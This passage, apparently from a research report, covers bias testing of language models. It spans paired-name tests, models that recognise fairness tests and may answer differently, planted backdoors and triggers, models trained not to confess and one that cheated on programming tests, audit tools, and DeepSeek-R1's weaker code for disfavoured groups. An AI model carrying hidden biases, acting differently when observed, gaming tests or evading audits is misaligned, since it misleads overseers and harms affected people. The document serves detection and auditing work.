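Companies also use models as *agents*, which take several steps and may look things up before deciding. AgentFairBench set out to test whether working this way increases bias, but the model makes each decision in a single answer. Morla and colleagues varied only the instructions, telling the model to decide directly, reason first, imagine a panel discussion, or say whether it needed more information, which it never received.

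Three Claude models and Llama-3.1-8B made 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and triage. The more elaborate instructions did not consistently increase group differences. In four of 34 combinations of model, domain and instruction, all in hiring, the groups' scores differed more consistently than chance would explain. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. These results do not show what happens when an agent searches for information about an applicant and its early choices affect later ones.

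The decision being tested can also be unrealistic. A clinician who reviewed the triage cases objected that triage ranks patients by priority rather than rejecting them. A gap in the benchmark's yes-or-no escalation decisions may therefore not correspond to a gap in how a hospital treats patients.

### What else changes with the name

Changing the name in a paired test can change more than the implied group, because names also suggest other traits. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what each of the 30 names they used suggested. The volunteers always identified the intended race, but they also rated Black-associated names as lower in social status 56% of the time, and never did so for white-associated names. They assumed that people with Hispanic-associated names were born abroad in 95% of ratings, compared with none for the other groups. Ten volunteers recruited by the researchers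 are not a representative sample, but a difference in how a model responds to such names cannot be attributed to race alone.

Names can also suggest age, because first names go in and out of fashion, and they can suggest religion. If a tester represents Danes with Christian names and Moroccans with Muslim ones, a model biased against Muslims will seem biased against Moroccans. Adding Christian Moroccans and Muslim Danes would help separate the two biases, although some of those applicants would be unusual.

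A paired test can also mislead when changing the group creates an unusual combination of details. Suppose a loan file mentions a school in Cusco and ten years with a Peruvian mining company. If the tester changes only the applicant's nationality, from Peruvian to Danish, the model may react to the mismatch rather than to the nationality. Changing the school and employer as well makes the applicant more plausible, but then a different decision could be due to the employer. The tester can avoid this problem by using files without such details, but real files often contain them.

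Even an accurate label can make a text unusual. People writing in English often mention a person's race only when the person is not white. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that paired tests do not account for such differences in how groups appear in training data. They inserted racial labels into sentences, such as a description of a cartoonist's job, and had models classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Many of the models wrongly classified sentences about white people as negative more often than sentences about most other groups.

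The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility towards white people. They suggest that phrases such as "a White cartoonist" are rare in training text, and that the models make more mistakes on unfamiliar wording. They found similar irregularities in tests of gender and sexuality, for other groups that writers usually leave unlabelled. Their explanation is still a conjecture, and the models were small and mostly old. Testing it properly would require training a model on text that labels every group equally often.

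A tester can check for this problem by including a version with no label. If "a White cartoonist" gets a worse classification than "a cartoonist", the label may be responsible, although readers may not assume that an unlabelled cartoonist is white. The problem is probably smaller in loan files, which normally list every applicant's nationality. Labels also cannot explain gaps that appear when only names differ.

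### Can the group change while everything else stays the same?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has made a deeper objection to paired tests. They treat race like a drug in a medical trial, which researchers can give to one person and withhold from an otherwise identical one. She argues that race consists partly of social relations and meanings, including where people live, how institutions treat them and what others take their names to imply, so it can't be isolated in this way. A test that removes all of these leaves hardly anything of race to measure. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore requires a judgement about what belongs to race and what is a fair basis for a decision.

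One reply is that the test changes only the applicant's file. The tester asks whether the model decides differently when it receives a different signal, and does not have to imagine the same applicant born into another group. Morla and colleagues describe their method as changing a signal of how others perceive a person, and do not claim to change the person's race. This reply is especially convincing for a language model, because the text is all it receives about the applicant. If a model rejects a file only when the nationality field contains "Peruvian", the bank is treating the applicant differently because of that word, whatever nationality consists of.

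A paired test can miss bias that works through details associated with a group. Suppose someone trains a model to mark down Peruvian schools and employers. A test that changes only the stated nationality and keeps those details the same will find no bias, even though the model was altered to harm Peruvians and does so. The tester has to decide whether such details are legitimate evidence or stand-ins for the group, and no calculation can settle that. Running one test that changes only the nationality and another that also changes the details that usually go with it would at least show where the results differ.

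### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell that they are being tested, but this is hard to measure. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that a question that works well for detecting whether one model recognizes a test can do little better than chance with another. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier prompts and asked what the purpose had been, first with a list of possible answers and then without one.

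| What the prompt contained | Called it a fairness test, with a list of answers | Called it a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| One file under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| One file four times, differing only in a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Four different files, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Four different files, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
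| A single file | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

Models seem to have chosen "fairness" because it was on the list, since they also chose it for 74% of mixed sets that contained no racial comparison. The answers they gave in their own words are more reliable, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Judging by those answers, models usually recognise a test when the prompt repeats one file under several names, but rarely when it contains a mixed set or a single file.

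It is less clear whether the measured bias changes when models recognise a test. Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests differed only in the names, most models nearly always gave everyone the same amount, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the gap was $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious test and adjusted their answers. Lukk also suggests that they may have learned to answer carefully when a prompt resembles a bias test, or may have divided the money equally because equal treatment is right when nothing relevant differs.

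Part of the increase may also be chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences add to the average instead of cancelling out. Requests about different situations produce many such differences, which are absent when the shares are equal.

Lukk regards the equal shares as specific to race and gender, because models seldom divided the money equally when the requests gave different reasons for needing help. But those reasons are relevant to the decision. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested also gave tied ranks every time when files differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. This suggests that models treat applicants equally when nothing relevant differs, whether or not race is involved. Recognising a fairness test could still have affected the ranks, because the models usually took the hobby comparison for one too.

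In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, a study of gender bias, Gao and Kreiss (2025) argue that their results could arise without models recognising tests, simply because the bias tests in a model's training data differ from the rest of that data. Either way, an obvious test may produce fairer answers than ordinary use.

Test recognition also does not easily explain the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. If models had suppressed a bias against Black candidates in the simple prompts, the realistic prompts should have revealed it, but the gaps favoured Black candidates. A researcher could isolate the effect of recognition by giving models the same mixed sets with and without a statement that the sets are a fairness test, then comparing the gaps between groups.

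Until someone does that, the safest design is to send each file in a separate request, as the loan test does, so that the model never sees the two versions together. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, no model described a single file as a fairness test in response to an open question. Separate requests do not help if the bias depends on a trigger that none of the test files contains.

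## How can testers find a bias when they do not know the group or the trigger?

A paired test covers only the groups and circumstances the tester thinks to include. A lender that bought an altered model may not know that the model disadvantages Peruvians, or that it does so only when they ask for a business loan.

### How large is the search?

If the lender compares 100 nationalities with the Danes on 20 tasks, it makes 2,000 comparisons. It needs about 1,420 files for each task to detect a 3-point gap, under the same assumptions as before and with a Bonferroni correction for all the comparisons. That makes about 2.9 million answers, which would cost less than $1,200 at the price Young and Matthews paid.

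Triggers make the search far more expensive. With 1,000 candidate triggers, there are two million comparisons, and each combination of task and trigger needs about 2,280 files. The lender would have to collect 4.6 billion answers, which would cost nearly $1.9 million. Even 1,000 triggers is a very short list, since 10,000 common words make 100 million two-word phrases. If the right phrase made the model reject every Peruvian, ten files would be enough to reveal the bias, but testing every phrase would still cost about $800 million.

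*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models trained to accept a user's wrong suggestion whenever a certain phrase comes first. Without the phrase, they still answered about 88% of questions correctly, so a tester would have to guess it. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a similar phrase would rarely trigger the behavior.

Language models sometimes repeat their training text, so testers can look for the trigger in text that a model writes without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this with a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts was related to the planted behaviour, and it would not have set the behaviour off. The researchers' scoring method ranked this text second, between two texts of numbers and arithmetic.

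### Is it more useful to know the group or the trigger?

Some triggers are situations, which a tester can describe without guessing exact words. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes three sizes of Qwen2.5 trained to encourage extreme acts benefiting one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition, and at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

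The researchers then tried five ways of getting the model to reveal the secret, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's answer for it. None worked when the auditor didn't know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew the condition. With the politician's name, the success rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, so a technique that works 10% of the time would still score 0% about 4% of the time. But every technique failed on every model without the name, which is unlikely to be chance.

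For group bias, this suggests going through a list of groups before searching for triggers, especially since there are far fewer groups than possible triggers. The tester should also question an unaltered model for comparison. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest unaltered model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits. Direct questioning also produced false alarms in *Phantom Transfer*.

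A planted bias may also spread to similar groups, which would make it easier to find. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without examples of how to respond when the condition or the politician was different. It favoured the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations, usually one similar to the intended politician. A bias against Peruvians might likewise spread to Bolivians, unless the training included examples of treating Bolivians fairly.

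### Letting a language model choose what to test

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of what to test. Their method needs only the models' outputs. They used it to examine seven models from 2025 on job applications, loans and university admissions.

Their software sorts the files for a task into ten clusters of similar text and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files, but not the tested model's answers, and proposes factors that might sway a biased decision-maker, such as religion or formal writing. For the loan task, the language model proposed 256 factors. The software then removed duplicates and factors it could not vary without changing something else, which left 152.

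Another language model then writes two versions of each file, one with more of the factor and one with less of it or its opposite. The tested model reasons about each version and makes a decision. For the pairs in which the two decisions differ, McNemar's test compares how often the difference goes in each direction.

The researchers wanted to find only unstated biases, so the software drops a factor if it appears as a reason in more than 30% of either the tested model's ordinary answers or its answers to discordant pairs.

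When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 factors reached the statistical test, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0006. The software tests in stages, starting with 200 files and adding more each time. Repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the early thresholds are stricter:

α(t) = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here *t* is the share of the files used so far, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the cut-off for the final threshold, about 3.43 in this case. Halfway through, a result counts only if its p-value is below about one in a million. The software also drops any factor that has less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. These rules cut the cost by about a third. The study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each of the 52 biases it found.

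One of those biases concerned religion. The software added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. When the decision differed between versions of an application, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its answers. In one pair, it treated the same debt as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and as acceptable for the other.

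The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.4 to 7.0 points for this gap, but their formula treats the two versions as separate samples. Their paired test implies a narrower range, roughly 2 to 5 points, so the evidence for this bias is stronger than the reported interval suggests.

### What the automated search can miss

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a Gemma model through its system prompt. The method found 34 of 40 secret biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it wrongly classified them as biases the model had stated openly. This mistake was especially likely with ethnicity and religion.

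This was an easier test than a real search. The planted biases used factors that the method had already proposed, so the test does not show how often it would propose the right one. The model was also instructed to always approve or always reject based on the factor, a far larger bias than 3 points. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which have differing decisions, and a significance threshold of 0.001, the method has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.6 points.

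The results also vary between runs. In five runs on the same loan data and model, the method found a gender bias every time but an ethnic bias only twice. A lender that ran it once could easily miss the ethnic bias.

Biases involving rare groups are even harder to find. If 1% of a lender's files mention Peru, a random sample of 30 has only a 26% chance of including one. The language model proposing groups to test might suggest "minority ethnicity" instead, which mixes many groups. If 2% of the altered files named Peruvians and the tested model rejected an extra 30% of them, the overall gap would be only 0.6 percentage points.

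A trigger that does not appear in the files is an even bigger problem, because the language model is unlikely to propose it. More files of the same kind will not help if they also lack the trigger. The lender can add its own factors to the search, such as a full list of nationalities and a few suspected triggers. Experts can also write the test questions. With guidance from a social scientist, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,000 questions for *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?* and found antisemitic, Islamophobic and xenophobic biases in well-known open models. A list like this covers familiar prejudices better than an unusual bias that somebody planted.

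A tester looking for induced bias should also keep the factors that the method drops because the model's answers mention them. Someone could plant a bias that the answers openly justify, and it would do just as much harm as a hidden one. In one hiring test, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the method did not report this as a hidden bias because 79% of the model's answers cited English.

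### Training the model a little further

A tester who can fine-tune the model may be able to find a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested whether a model that already has a behaviour needs less training to show it everywhere than a model that has to learn it.

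They fine-tune the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, without the trigger, but let only a random fraction *p* of the trainable numbers change. They then compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

R = e(p) / e(1)

Here e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after the limited training, and e(1) is the same measure when all the trainable numbers can change. A high R at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. The fraction has to be in the right range, because a model learns nothing if *p* is too small, and any model learns the behaviour if *p* is too large.

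The researchers tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, an ordinary open-weight model. An earlier large search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With *p* at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

They also used models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours, after checking that each model showed its documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour more than half the time on prompts designed to bring it out, and clearly more than 20 percentage points more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B. Only 7 of 13 models passed. The method distinguished all seven from the original, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

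One of the six models that failed the check had a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, so the researchers did not try the method on it. Because the check removed the weakest behaviours, the method's success on the other seven models is poor evidence that it would find a bias affecting 3 loans in 100.

To use this method on the loan model, a tester could write a set of unjustified refusals for each nationality and see which set the model learns most easily. Testing 100 nationalities would take 100 sets, regardless of the number of possible triggers. Kane and colleagues' runs on an 8-billion-weight model took about 18 minutes of processor time on average, so three runs for each of the 100 nationalities would take about 88 hours. The tester would have to repeat the runs on the original model, because an absorbed prejudice could also make some refusals easier to learn. Nobody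 has yet measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

### Comparing the model with its original

If the tester has the original model, any difference between it and the suspect model is a possible clue. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) uses the probabilities that the models assign to each possible next word. Fine-tuning tends to shift these slightly, even on unrelated questions.

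One method trains a small add-on that makes the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on has about 4 million parameters, compared with the model's 3 billion, so it cannot copy every change. It learns the most consistent change and misses many of the scattered ones, including those that keep the bias out of unrelated answers. The bias is therefore easier to see in the imitation than in the altered model.

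The researchers planted a preference for owls in one Llama model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An automated auditor that was not told what to look for identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions with the altered model and 70% of sessions with the imitation. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%. The method worked less well on Qwen, where detection rose from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

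Talaei and colleagues planted these preferences with a technique that suits their add-on, and they expect the method to work less well on poisoned data and triggers. They have not tested it on demographic stereotypes, which may change a model less uniformly than a preference for owls does.

A tester with access to the activations can compare those too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five positions *j* in a text, they calculated the average difference in activations:

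δⱼ = average of (hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,original)

The calculation resembles Tripathy and Buckmann's, but it compares two models on the same text, whereas theirs compared two names in the same model. The researchers found the words closest to this vector. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector, which made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model that had acquired a preference for cats put them into a joke meant to be about a barista and a physicist.

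An AI agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 combinations of model and training data. An agent that could only send up to 50 prompts did so for 39%.

These models were probably unusually easy to examine. Nearly all of a model's training examples shared one subject, so the model could reduce its error by keeping that subject active even in unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues added one ordinary text for every ten training documents, the traces became much weaker. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general subject. In two of the three small models tested, the added text did relatively little to weaken what the fine-tuning had taught.

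Data poisoning normally produces a mixture of this kind, because the attacker supplies only a small part of the data. A trigger would probably weaken the traces further, because the model would learn not to show the behaviour in ordinary text. The 91% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often testers would find a bias that a data supplier had planted.

The comparison does not always need the exact original model. For five sets of false facts, it worked about as well with an earlier version from before chat training.

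A *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, can compare even unrelated models and find features present in only one of the two. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found features that the researchers labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and "American exceptionalism". Turning these features up made the models mention the Communist Party or American exceptionalism even in answers about other countries. Open-ended searches have rarely found anything related to nationality, as this one did, but only paired prompts could show whether either feature affects how the models treat applicants.

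### Which tools help an investigator?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these tools on the same task, using 14 planted behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every test, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

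| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |

The last three tools don't need access to activations, though a hosted service may not allow all of them. Without the helper, these tools worked no better than chatting, partly because the agent used them too little or chose poor prompts.

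Tools that examined or changed activations helped on the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it correctly. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

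Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool beat chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. That result may be more relevant to group bias, because someone planting such a bias would probably use examples of the biased behaviour.

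### Do these results apply to group bias?

Few of the models in these studies have anything like a group bias. Even the preference for Russia concerns the Russian state's interests, not how the model treats Russian people.

Another AuditBench behaviour is closer to group bias, though the group is defined by employer. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and ordinary feedback to other people. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that used activations helped. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the weaker training against confession.

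A model trained to reject Peruvians might similarly invent Peruvian applicants. But this would be less likely if the trigger were rare, or if the training data mentioned many nationalities equally often.

Group bias is also harder to recognise from a single answer than most of the other behaviours. An investigator can spot flattery or an invented citation that way, but seldom a wrongful rejection. But groups are easy to list, and once the tester suspects the right one, a paired test can measure a gap too small to notice by reading. A fairer comparison of tools would use models with planted biases of known size against several nationalities, with and without triggers, and let the investigator run paired tests.

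### What can a clean result rule out?

A tester who sees only a model's outputs can estimate an upper limit on how often a particular bias affects ordinary cases. Suppose the lender picks 3,000 of its own applications at random and finds that changing the nationality from Danish to Peruvian does not change any decision. That change would then very probably affect fewer than 0.1% of such applications. The test does not rule out a bias against Bolivians, or one triggered by a phrase that someone adds to an application next month.

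A tester who can fine-tune a model can look for behaviours with unknown triggers. But nobody has established how often this method misses a bias, so a tester who finds none cannot yet say how confident to be that there is none.

Testers can conclude more if they have a trusted copy of the original model. If its weights are identical to those of the model in use, nobody has changed them since the copy was made, and any new bias must come from the instructions or software around the model. If the weights differ, comparing activations may reveal heavy training on one subject, but finding nothing does not rule out training on a few biased examples mixed with many ordinary ones. Talaei and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that hidden behaviours can be planted in a way that is provably undetectable, even with full access to the model.

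Testers with access to the training data can also look for the examples that planted the bias. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning samples of their training data were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three examples with the highest rating was. But their poisoned examples openly encouraged extreme acts, which made them easier to spot than polite rejection letters.

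## Has it been found in deployed models, and can intent be shown?

Researchers planted nearly all the biases in the detection studies, so they knew what there was to find. With a deployed model, outsiders have to establish both that a bias exists and that someone intended it. The most discussed case is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned certain groups and places that are politically sensitive in China.

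### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike is a US company that sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about insecure code. Its researchers ran the full 671-billion-weight model directly, so any filter that DeepSeek adds to its own app could not have affected the results. They wrote 50 coding tasks across ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and 121 versions of a one-line system prompt stating who the code was for. The versions combined kinds of organisation with phrases such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers ran each task five times with each version, giving 30,250 answers per model.

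A judge model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human scored 85 randomly chosen answers as a check, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. But 85 answers is fewer than one for each of the 121 wordings, so the check cannot show whether the judge was equally accurate for every group.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt named no organisation or group, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is 43%. The company also reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code for Uyghurs and for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, but does not give the rates.

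R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, R1 often drew up a detailed plan for the program, sometimes after noting that Falun Gong was sensitive and that helping might be against policy. It then declined in a single sentence.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. It produced a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. The site had severe flaws every time they repeated the request, while the flaws in a comparable site for a football fan club were much milder. The Uyghur prompt combined several sensitive terms, so the test does not show which of them mattered.

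### How strong is the Tibet result?

CrowdStrike publishes no test statistic for the Tibet comparison. The calculations below are not CrowdStrike's, and use only the published rates and sample sizes.

Each wording produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, the average of the two rates is 23.1%, and

z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. This would be fair evidence if Tibetan control systems had been the only wording tested, but 120 wordings were compared with the baseline. If none had any effect, about two would look at least this much worse by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 120 comparisons requires a z of about 3.5.

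Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out an especially bad result. An earlier Washington Post report on the tests, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, gives some support to that suspicion. It said that 22.8% of R1's answers were flawed when the code was for an industrial control system and no group was named. If this figure and the one for Tibet come from the same runs, the mention of Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, and z falls to 1.1. This comparison is fairer because only the mention of the group changes.

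Pooling the wordings could make the evidence much stronger. CrowdStrike lists eleven general kinds of organisation, 13 named organisations and eight geopolitical phrases. These yield exactly 121 wordings if the eleven kinds, and a version with no organisation, each appeared once with every phrase and once without any, and the named organisations appeared only without a phrase (12 × 9 + 13 = 121). If so, Tibet featured in 12 wordings and 3,000 answers. Compared with another 3,000 answers that mention no place or group, a gap of just 3 points, say 20% against 23%, would give a z of 2.8, above the threshold of about 2.7 for eight comparisons. Pooling also leaves less room to choose the worst wording afterwards. CrowdStrike's claim about Tibet in general may rest on such an analysis, but readers cannot check it without the rates.

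Pairing answers by task would also help, because every wording used the same 50 tasks and some are presumably much easier to get wrong than others. If the share of vulnerable answers varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, z for the original comparison would rise from 2.2 to about 2.7. Reaching 3.5 would require a standard deviation of about 33 points, with the answers to most tasks nearly always safe or nearly always flawed.

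These figures describe the 50 tasks CrowdStrike chose. Generalising to other code also means allowing for the Tibet effect to vary between tasks. If it had a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the 2.7 would drop back to 2.2. As with the loan files, reducing this uncertainty requires more tasks rather than more runs of each.

A z of this size can easily be interpreted as either bias or chance. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave models different user identities and scanned their code for security problems. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the scanner flagged 48 problems when no identity was given and between 34 and 71 for each identity. The researchers saw no systematic pattern in these problems, although identity was associated with several other measures of code quality. Yet if each identity produced about the same number of answers, 71 against 48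 gives a z of 2.1, nearly the same as for Tibet. The researchers were probably right not to make much of this difference, since it was the most extreme of many comparisons.

### Do later models do the same?

The closest thing to a replication is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), which tested four newer Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor, and its report calls for banning untrusted models, including the Chinese ones it tested, from government and critical infrastructure.

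When the prompt said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for two other models. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude. If that last difference is real, Claude also gives some customers safer code than others, although the report treats its result as reassuring.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists wordings for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the published vulnerability figures cover only the US agency, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Tibet result. The comparison also adds a country and a kind of organisation together, so it can't separate their effects. A Chinese government agency was among the wordings and would have been a better control, but the report gives no score for it. Only 1,016 answers were scored for vulnerabilities, about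 200 per model across all the tasks and wordings, and there are no significance tests.

Booz Allen's study of refusals has a better design because many of its requests came in two versions, such as a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and the same tool for Russian ones. If a model refuses only the Chinese version, a general reluctance to do security work or help the US government doesn't explain the refusal. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases. That must be an exaggeration, because its own chart shows no average refusal rate above 80% on China-related tasks, but the pattern may still be real.

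Hirundo, a company that sells modified models, ran a narrower test of Qwen3-Coder, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). Hirundo had the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer. Hirundo then used software to attack the finished applications, so the result did not depend on a judge model's rating.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that at least one attack succeeded against 70% of the applications for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. With 190 applications for each contractor, z is again about 2.2. Nearly half of the applications for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer. Hirundo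 chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small trial, so the size of the gap probably does not carry over to other tasks. As of 1 November 2026, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

Hirundo then trained the model to drop its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, after which none of the three gaps it had reported was statistically significant. Luria takes this as proof that the weakness was in the weights and that removing the political alignment removed it. There was already little doubt that the weakness was in the weights, since Hirundo ran the model itself and varied only the customer. Showing that removing the alignment removed the weakness requires testing whether the gap changed. Even if the 11-point gap between the contractors had fallen to zero, the change would be only about 1.6 standard errors. Three gaps shrinking together is better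 evidence than one, but the modified model still had a significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer.

### Sabotage, side effect or association?

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine what caused the flaws it found in DeepSeek's code, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Booz Allen likewise says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. Some readers of the CrowdStrike study nevertheless inferred a hostile motive. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote of "combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". A Republican congressman quoted by Uren said the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine US security.

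One of CrowdStrike's examples does not look much like sabotage. R1's payment code for a financial institution in Tibet had serious security holes, but it was also not valid PHP, the language requested. Someone who wanted to break into Tibetan systems would want the code to run. Still, one example cannot rule out sabotage, and an attempt to train R1 to sabotage code could have gone badly.

CrowdStrike favors the explanation that the behavior is a side effect of training. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained R1 to take official positions on Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. The model could have learned to associate those names with something bad and then behaved badly when they appeared, which would be a form of emergent misalignment. This is plausible because other narrow training has had broad effects, but it is still a conjecture.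 A researcher could test it by training a Western model to take the same political positions and measuring the security of its code before and after.

The bias might also come from ordinary associations in the training data. The Washington Post report suggests that code from regions such as Tibet may be of lower quality or come from less experienced programmers. A model that imitates its data would then write worse code when told it was working there. A Slashdot commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that the model wastes its reasoning on why an odd detail matters, and that mentioning the Monty Python film crew might have the same effect.

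| What a tester could look for | Intended penalty | Side effect of political training | Ordinary associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap already present before political training | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Gap for remote regions with no political significance | No | Unlikely | Yes |
| Gap for widely hated groups that Beijing did not single out | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Training examples that pair the group with deliberately flawed code | Yes | No | No |

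The published results do not clearly favour one explanation. The highest rate reported, 42.1%, was for control systems run by the Islamic State, a group that Western models refuse to help at all. This suggests that R1 may respond to a group's bad reputation in general. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* adds that R1's most secure code was for American customers. That fits poorly with a theory of sabotage against China's rivals, and it is the opposite of what Hirundo found in Qwen3-Coder. The Post's report mentions the commercial explanation that DeepSeek wanted to win American customers.

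CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and often found even stronger biases than in R1. If the original Llama does not show these biases, they must have come from R1's answers, as the planted adverts did in Chaudhari and colleagues' distillation experiments. That would be evidence against the biases coming from web text that every developer uses, but R1's answers could pass on an accidental bias as easily as a deliberate one.

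The refusals are more likely to be intended than the flawed code. They are frequent, they differ sharply from what Western models do, and R1's reasoning sometimes mentions policy. But DeepSeek may have meant the model to avoid political discussion of Falun Gong without considering whether it should write a payment page for the group's members.

### Why Grok is a different kind of case

xAI acknowledged and described the unauthorised instruction behind Grok's "white genocide" remarks in May 2025. The instruction shows what the employee who wrote it wanted, but it does not establish that xAI's management wanted the same thing, and the company denied that it did. A finding of intent therefore also has to specify whose intent.

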